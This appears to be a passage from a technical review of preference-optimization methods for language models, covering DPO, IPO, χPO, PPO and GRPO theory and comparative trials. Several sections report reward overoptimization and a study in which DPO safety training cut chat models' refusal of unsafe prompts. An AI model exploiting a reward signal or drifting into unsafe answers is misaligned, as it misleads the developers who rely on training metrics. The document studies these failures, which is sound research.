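Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two responses. With many labels for this pair and β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratio margin ρ is 13.9 nats, and IPO's when it is 3 nats. With a single label in favour of the first response, the data show a preference of 100%, and the losses at β = 0.1 become:

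| Margin ρ (nats) | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 13.9 | 0.223 | 79 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 9,025 |

IPO's loss is lowest at 1/(2β), which is 5 nats here. DPO's loss keeps falling, and β changes only how fast, so DPO's optimum gives the rejected response zero probability however heavy the KL penalty is meant to be. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) repeats the argument for datasets that record two responses per prompt. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that no preference is certain.

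A reward model trained on the same label would also widen its reward gap without limit, so the result depends on when training stops for each method. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice, partly because developers regularize them. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. If reward-model training stops at a gap of 3, RLHF's optimum at β = 0.1 has a margin of 30 nats, which is large but finite.

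The argument predicts that IPO will beat DPO on one-sided labels, and it gives a reason to expect RLHF to beat DPO too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the first part on a problem with three responses and one label for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always gave the top-ranked response, at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment did not use a language model or measure answer quality.

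### How early stopping hides the difference

In that experiment, each step used nine examples drawn from three pairs, so DPO trained on each pair about 54,000 times. Developers often train a language model on each pair just once.

The margin also grows slowly. If gradient descent could adjust one pair's margin directly, reaching βρ = 10 would take about 145 times as long as reaching βρ = 5. Any practical run ends long before the margin becomes extreme, and a larger β leaves the margin smaller when training stops. β therefore controls how far the policy moves, even though it does not change the theoretical end point.

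Training for a single pass over the data also protects against overfitting. The model sees each pair only once, so each update is a noisy step towards minimizing the expected loss over all the labels people might have given. That loss has a finite minimum as long as people sometimes disagree. Memorizing a label lowers the model's loss only if it sees the same pair again. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit this kind of overfitting.

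Tuning can also remove most of what makes IPO different. In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO's best β on the 8-billion-parameter chat model set a target margin of 500 nats, which many pairs probably never came close to reaching. The theory describes the two losses correctly, but the advantage it predicted for IPO did not appear there.

### Where the lost probability goes

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. If training lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −10 to −30 and the rejected one's from −12 to −60, the log-ratios are −20 and −48, and the margin is 28 nats. At β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.06 even though the chosen response becomes almost 500 million times less likely.

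IPO allows this too. If the rejected response had fallen only to −37, the margin would be exactly 5 nats and IPO's loss would be zero, with the chosen response still at −30.

Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must gain whatever probability these two lose. That shift hardly matters by itself, because the two exact texts began with only about 0.005% of the total. It becomes a problem if all the responses similar to the chosen one also become less likely, which can happen because the model computes all their probabilities with the same weights. The model must then write something else more often, and the training loss doesn't depend on what that is.

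Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. Earlier papers had blamed it on limited model capacity, long responses or the interaction of many examples. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with responses of a single token. The largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts, included these:

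| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the first, training a model to prefer "No" made it say "Yes".

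This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, suppose the vectors lay on a line, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. If "No" were chosen and "Never" rejected, the update would move the state towards "Yes", raising the score of "Yes" and lowering the other two. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or opposite token.

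For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on groups of 512 from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement. The derivation treats the internal states as freely adjustable and sets a large set of coefficients to one, so the experiment tested whether the theory's predictions hold despite these simplifications.

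The most serious result is that safety training with DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the models on these pairs. The share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly being trained to prefer one refusal to another, as in the test with "No" and "Never". The models had written these responses just before training, so using a model's own samples does not prevent displacement.

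Displacement can also be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with three equally likely responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the others. Suppose annotators compare only the first two and prefer the second. If DPO learns a margin of 2 nats, the linear model extends the trend to the third response, and the probabilities become 2%, 12% and 87%. The chosen response has lost almost two-thirds of its probability to the third, which no annotator saw. This is the right result if quality keeps rising along the line, but if it doesn't, DPO has put the same 87% on a bad response.

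Later theory confirms that a low loss can't distinguish these cases. Wills and colleagues prove that if the loss is within 0.01 of its lowest possible value, how often the policy shifts relative probability towards the preferred one of two responses is within about 14 percentage points of the best any policy could do. They add that both responses may still lose probability, so this accuracy doesn't show that the model writes better answers. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards grow towards infinity and even the chosen responses end up with almost no probability.

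### Why offline data need wider coverage

The problem with unseen responses arises even when labels are not one-sided. Labels that compare only two responses do not determine the probability of a third, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs moved it to different paths, as we would expect if the loss doesn't determine which paths gain probability.

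Song and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem about offline and online methods. They measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that a policy can reach. Let $C_{\text{all}}$ be the largest ratio for any policy, and $C_{\text{near}}$ the largest for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses drawn from the reference policy, the shortfall from the best value of the shared objective is at most of order

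$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}.$$

RLHF needs data coverage only near the reference policy because it samples from the current policy and directly penalizes those samples' KL divergence from the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal RLHF policy's divergence can't exceed 2R/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. DPO applies its penalty only through the responses in the dataset.

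An example shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses, and the optimal policy gives each of those two a probability of 50%. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward that is 0.01 too low for both responses multiplies each probability by 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy has the worst possible value of the objective, even though its implicit reward is off by only 0.01 on the data.

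A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be large. If the third response had a reference log-probability of −200, giving it 9.5% probability would add about 19 nats to the divergence and lower the objective by 1.9.

Song and colleagues get this separation by bounding the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards. The two methods then optimize over different sets of reward functions, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem of Swamy and colleagues that RLHF and DPO share their optima whatever the coverage. Song and colleagues justify the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model's score for the third response were unbounded.

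The theorem compares worst-case guarantees and doesn't predict how often DPO will fail. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence limit is 20 nats. By Song and colleagues' calculation, a response with a 50% probability after training can then be up to $e^{40}$ times as likely as it was under the reference. They knew when they wrote the paper that online methods had often beaten offline ones, so the theorem may explain that result but didn't predict it.

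### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty itself is too weak, for RLHF as well as DPO. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples. The policy has made this response 1,000 times as likely, but this adds only 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of that ratio. The data contain very little evidence about such a rare response, so its estimated reward may be badly wrong.

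The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues prove that it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

and it also clips the resulting reward gaps. The extra $z$ has a large effect on the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty can let a response become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, while the chi-squared version limits the increase to roughly 11 times.

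Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. With ten preference pairs, their example has these values:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Common, bad | 40% | 0 | 0 |

If neither rare response appears in the data, the true and mistaken rewards fit the data equally well, and training may select the mistaken one. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the rare bad response 94% of the probability, and the policy's true average reward falls to 0.03, from 0.30 for the reference policy. χPO gives the bad response 26% and the common acceptable one 72%, and its true average reward is 0.36.

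Raising β to 0.5 would prevent DPO's failure here and give a reward of about 0.33. The difference between DPO and χPO grows in versions of this example with more data and correspondingly rarer rare responses. DPO then still needs a fairly large β to avoid the bad response, which also keeps it from moving towards the acceptable one, while χPO can safely use a much smaller β.

The guarantee for χPO depends only on how well the data cover the policy that χPO is compared with, not every policy it might have learned. The guarantee still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum, and the best β depends on quantities that developers don't know. The example also gives no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO, because a reward model with the same mistaken scores, optimized exactly with the same KL penalty, would produce the same bad policy.

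### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

These theories suggest that a model trained with a direct alignment method should get worse when it moves too far from the reference policy, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested this on TL;DR summarization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts.

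For all three losses, win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often performed best after only 25% of the first pass through the data, then declined as the divergence kept growing. The 1B model reached high divergences and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. A win rate based on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many runs.

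Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, it is

$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d).$$

This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the formula.

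The decline supports the coverage theories more than the argument about one-sided labels. It began during the first pass, before the models had seen any pair twice, so memorized labels can't easily explain it. SLiC's results also support the coverage theories. Its loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1/β, so minimizing it doesn't require an ever-wider margin, yet SLiC overoptimized about as much as DPO did.

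IPO did better, as its designers had predicted, but part of its advantage may come from a difference in scale, which would fit with the near-tie after tuning. Rafailov and colleagues used the same values of β for the methods, and at the same β their version of IPO moves the policy about half as far as DPO while margins are small. It may also have helped that IPO, unlike SLiC, pulls a margin back when it overshoots the target.

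The decline was hard to predict from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs tracked the win rate. Win rates initially rose even as the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. Length did not fully explain the decline, since a version of DPO with a penalty on long answers also overoptimized.

### Which repairs improved scores

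Song and colleagues used their theorem to design a repair called HyPO. It keeps DPO's loss on the offline pairs but also samples responses from the current policy and penalizes their KL divergence. The new samples need no labels and no reward model. The results were:

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, TL;DR win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
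| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results are averages over three runs, and the gain on the 2.8B model is much larger than the variation between runs. On MT-Bench, the model had scored 8.10 before training. DPO lowered that score, and HyPO only avoided the drop. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's did in an earlier paper with a similar setup.

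These gains don't show that the online samples were essential. If the DPO runs had already passed the peak that Rafailov and colleagues found, raising β alone would also have improved the win rate and lowered the divergence. A comparison with DPO at its best β would separate the two explanations.

To counter likelihood displacement, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. DPO then raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Adding an imitation term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

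The imitation term has had mixed results in other studies. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with such a term can still overoptimize when the data cover the responses poorly. An imitation term may have helped ORPO and DPOP in Li's mathematics tests, but ORPO's chat scores rose when Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation into a separate fine-tuning stage.

Another repair is meant to preserve abilities that the preference data don't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that after training on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained with DPO and IPO were less accurate on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and on the math tests GSM8K and MATH. A method with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy kept its accuracy on all three. IPO's finite margin did not prevent the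 loss because it limits only the ratio between two responses in the dataset, so the model's answers to other prompts can still change.

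## Head-to-head trials of PPO and DPO

The coverage theories predict that RLHF will outperform DPO, while the equality theorem predicts a tie. In the first published trial, DPO beat PPO, which fits neither prediction. PPO won most later trials, but the two methods often received different amounts of information, tuning and computation.

### How good was PPO in 2023?

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summarization, starting both from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. DPO's win rate was 61% and PPO's was 57%. The gap was wider on news articles, which neither method had trained on, with DPO at 36% and PPO at 26%.

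PPO trained on extra Reddit posts that DPO never used, and the team hardly tuned DPO's β. But it is unclear whether the PPO training worked. Human raters preferred PPO's summaries to those of the fine-tuned model, which had no preference training, only 57% of the time. With 122 judgments, that result could be due to chance. GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries 68% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness.

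The PPO baseline for dialogue was worse. It was a public model with roughly 6 billion parameters, and it never beat a base model with 2.8 billion. We can learn little about what PPO can do from a run that fails this badly.

DPO's lead on film reviews is harder to dismiss, because for that task Rafailov and colleagues normalized PPO's rewards, tuned its hyperparameters and tried four penalty settings for each method.

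### Does DPO allow policies that PPO rules out?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* why DPO led academic benchmarks when the developers of ChatGPT had used PPO. They first proved that the policies PPO can reach by optimizing a best-fitting reward model are a proper subset of those that minimize DPO's loss.

Their proof of the second part uses three responses. The reference policy gives the first two 50% each and never produces the third. The data contain one label, which prefers the first response to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

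$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big).$$

Any policy with $b=0$ minimizes it, including one that gives the first response 10% probability and the third 90%. PPO can't reach that policy because its KL penalty would be infinite.

Like Song and colleagues' example, this one depends on a response that the reference policy never produces. Suppose the reference policy instead gives the third response a probability of 0.1%. A reward model that scores it 0.84 above the first response fits the single label as well as any other, and at β = 0.1 the RLHF optimum then favours the third response by about nine to one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a difference between the two methods for real language models. It also doesn't contradict the equality theorem, which assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

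Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 11% to 23%. The reward model overrated some unseen responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. The theorem can't explain this, since the reference policy already gave that response 11%. The explicit KL penalty may have helped, as the team argues, but an exact optimizer would still have raised the probability of any response that the reward model overrated enough.

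### Safety training with old and new responses

For a larger test, Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The starting model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Separate evaluation models scored the results:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness, relative to a public model |
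|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after the same extra fine-tuning | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Some of DPO's trouble came from the preference pairs it was trained on. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, one is still labeled as chosen, and DPO can make that response more likely. Removing these pairs raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and also improved helpfulness. Also removing the pairs in which both responses were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell sharply.

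Iterative DPO generates new responses in each round and labels them with a learned reward model, which gives it roughly the same kind of information as PPO. It matched PPO on safety, but its answers were still less helpful, so the new samples removed only part of PPO's advantage.

### The tuning that rescued PPO

Xu and colleagues suspected that earlier PPO baselines had been poorly tuned, and they measured the effects of three changes. The first was advantage normalization, which rescales the estimates of how much better than expected each response was, so that their size stays stable from batch to batch. The second was increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 responses. The third was slowly updating the reference policy, using a moving average of the trained policy's weights.

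| PPO version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, given here to a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. The APPS columns show the share of problems it solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column shows the share it solved within 1,000. Basic PPO lowered the model's APPS scores, and a developer who tried only basic PPO would have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

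Moving the reference policy during PPO training changes the objective as well as the quality of the optimization, because the objective PPO shares with DPO penalizes distance from a fixed reference. Most of the gain came from the other two changes, which don't alter the objective.

### Dialogue and code

On dialogue, even basic PPO outperformed both DPO and iterative DPO. The task used Llama 2 7B and the HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. An independent reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678, and basic PPO at 0.706.

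The gap looks smaller with other judges. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the tuned PPO model won 42 times and the DPO model 30 times, with 28 ties. PPO's lead of 12 is only about 1.4 standard errors. Human raters preferred PPO by 45% to 29%. PPO trains against a reward model, so a reward model used as the judge may share some of the same errors and score PPO too highly.

Xu and colleagues may have tuned DPO over too narrow a range of β. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.2 on this task and found little difference, but Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that DPO's best values on their chat data were between 0.003 and 0.01.

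PPO's advantage over DPO was much larger on code. For APPS, the team rewarded PPO when a program passed every test. They trained iterative DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, drawing five samples per problem from the model and using a known solution when all five failed. The shares of introductory problems solved within five attempts were:

| Model | Fine-tuned only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
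|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat DPO at every model size, but at 7B parameters PPO didn't improve on the fine-tuned model. On CodeContests, with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned model and 3.2% for iterative DPO. Plain DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

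These runs provide little evidence for or against the equality theorem. PPO trained on test results for every new program it generated, over 16 passes through the problems. DPO made only one pass because its results got worse with more training. The runs used no learned reward model, so the two methods weren't fitting the same labels.

The code experiments challenge the prediction that a bad reference policy should hurt both methods, which follows from the RLHF and DPO optima both reweighting that policy. On the 13B model, Xu and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned reference with the original pretrained model. DPO's average score on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. If this PPO run used the moving reference, as the best version did, the bad initial reference would have mattered less as training went on.

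### The same labels for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closer to a fair test. They trained a model with DPO on a dataset, then trained a reward model on the same pairs and ran PPO with the same prompts. The policy and reward model both started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released version of Llama 2. The overall score averages six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

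| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. A paired test across the datasets gives a p-value just below 0.05. But the paper also reports a second score for its standard PPO setup on UltraFeedback, 61.7, which is half a point lower than the score used in this comparison. That difference is almost as large as PPO's average lead.

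The averages also combine gains and losses. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage on safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO sharply lowered the model's safety score and PPO lowered it less. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through problems step by step, which may explain the reasoning gain.

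They then varied the other parts of the recipe:

| Change | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|
| Best preference dataset instead of the worst, with DPO | +9.5 |
| PPO instead of DPO, on the same data | +0.7 |
| 70B reward model instead of 13B, on the same data | +0.6 |
| Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The choice of dataset affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. Training on the worst dataset, Chatbot Arena 2024, lowered the model's score by 5.3 points. The reward model had little effect. Training the 13B reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the PPO policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower.

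Mathematics was an exception. With the 70B reward model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, and it reached 62% when PPO also used prompts from GSM8K's training set. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can use such prompts without new preference labels. A larger reward model also adds knowledge from a larger pretrained network, so the 0.7-point difference measured with equal-sized models is a fairer estimate of the algorithm's effect.

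The results held on Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model scored 65.8. The paper states in one sentence that DPO did better on this model, but DPO's score is the lowest of the three.

The team tuned the two methods fairly evenly, trying three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four penalty weights and several batch sizes for PPO. But PPO used much more computation. On UltraFeedback it took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. When the team sped PPO up by generating responses in larger batches, it finished in 12 hours instead of 60 and scored 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

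Even here, the two methods had different targets, because DPO used β = 0.01 and PPO used 0.05. These settings worked best for each method, so the trial is more useful to a developer choosing between them than as a test of the theorem. The best β also depended on the benchmark. Lowering PPO's β kept raising its AlpacaEval 2 score but reduced its GSM8K accuracy.

### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

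PPO and DPO differ in their loss and in where their responses come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in loss by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters. In place of human judgment, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the original pairs and later to evaluate the trained policies.

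The offline runs trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used a smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs, to label new responses as the policy produced them. Both therefore relied on the same original labels. The online runs used one set of hyperparameters, while the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, β and training length. The team compared the runs at equal KL divergence and didn't try to equalize computation, which was higher for online training.

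Online training did better at most levels of divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four tasks. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a policy offline on the result. It did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where most of the gap with online training closed. Coverage alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses could be slightly out of date.

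Training on better responses didn't solve the problem either. The final online policy was far better than the starting model, but a new policy trained offline on pairs of the online policy's responses was only slightly better. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

IPO's optimum reweights the reference policy, which here was the starting model. The theory therefore predicts an improvement on that model, and Tang and colleagues observed a small one. They had expected an improvement on the policy that generated the data, so they describe the result as one that existing theory fails to predict.

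Poor classification of preference pairs doesn't appear to explain why offline policies write worse responses than online ones. The smaller preference model classified 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But online policies classified under 50% of the same pairs correctly and still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. Offline training succeeded at classification, the task set by its loss, but this didn't lead to better responses.

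Neither kind of policy could rank its own samples better than chance. A policy at the optimum of the shared objective would have log-ratios that rank its own responses correctly, so Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal. Their conclusion undermines the equality theorem's assumption that both optimizations run to completion.

Replacing IPO with plain imitation of the winning response left a gap on most tasks. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

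### DPO with fresh samples

If the age of the responses causes the gap, DPO should improve when it trains on newer ones. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers varied how often the model that generated responses received the latest weights, which was never in offline DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 training steps in semi-online DPO, and every step in online DPO. They compared these versions with GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

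In the mathematics experiments, a program checked the final answers. Offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7% on 500 problems from MATH. Semi-online DPO, which updated the generator every 100 steps, reached 58.9%, and online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%. The standard errors were between 1 and 2 points, so the online and semi-online methods performed about the same, and all of them beat offline DPO.

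For open-ended chat, a public reward model scored the responses:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on ArenaHard, so neither is clearly better. Both far outperformed offline DPO.

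Offline DPO was at less of a disadvantage here than in most trials because it learned from the model's own responses, labelled by the same reward model or answer checker that GRPO used. GRPO could also use the size of every reward, while DPO kept only the best and worst response to each chat prompt, or one correct and one incorrect solution to each math problem. Losing that detail didn't hurt online DPO's performance. In some DPO runs, the reference policy changed along with the generator, so not every run had the fixed target that the theorem assumes.

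### How GRPO resembles DPO

*It Takes Two*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, relates online DPO to GRPO, which helps explain why the two methods did about equally well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the paper reports that GRPO with two responses per prompt matches GRPO with 16 because the useful signal is the contrast between good and bad responses.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives a version of the derivation for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose a group of $K$ responses contains $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect ones. The average reward is $m/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Let $s(y)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $y$. Without clipping, the GRPO update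 is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\big(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{incorrect}}\big)=\frac{1}{K\sqrt{mn}}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{incorrect}}\big(s(y_i)-s(y_j)\big).$$

DPO's update on one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big).$$

PPO and DPO both raise the log-probability of the better response and lower that of the worse one. They differ only in the weights. With one correct and one incorrect response, their updates point in the same direction. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar contrast for GRPO with clipping.

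Two methods can push the model in the same direction on every pair and still move it in opposite directions overall, because they weight the pairs differently. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows. GRPO's depends on how many responses in the group are correct. In a group of 16, it is 0.5 when eight are correct and 0.24 when only one is. If one pair pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1, weights of 2 and 1 produce a net increase, while weights of 1 and 2 produce a net decrease. This difference in weighting fits Gaikwad's conclusion that GRPO and DPO have different objectives.

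In small groups, every response is also more likely to get the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of two contains both correct and incorrect responses only 18% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends groups of two mainly for problems that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time.

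The calculation leaves out the KL penalty and the source of the responses. It gives a reason to expect similar results when DPO and GRPO train on similar fresh samples, but not when DPO trains offline. In Li's experiments on GSM8K, offline DPO did worse. The two 2026 derivations came after the trial by Lanchantin and colleagues, so they explain its near-tie but did not predict it.

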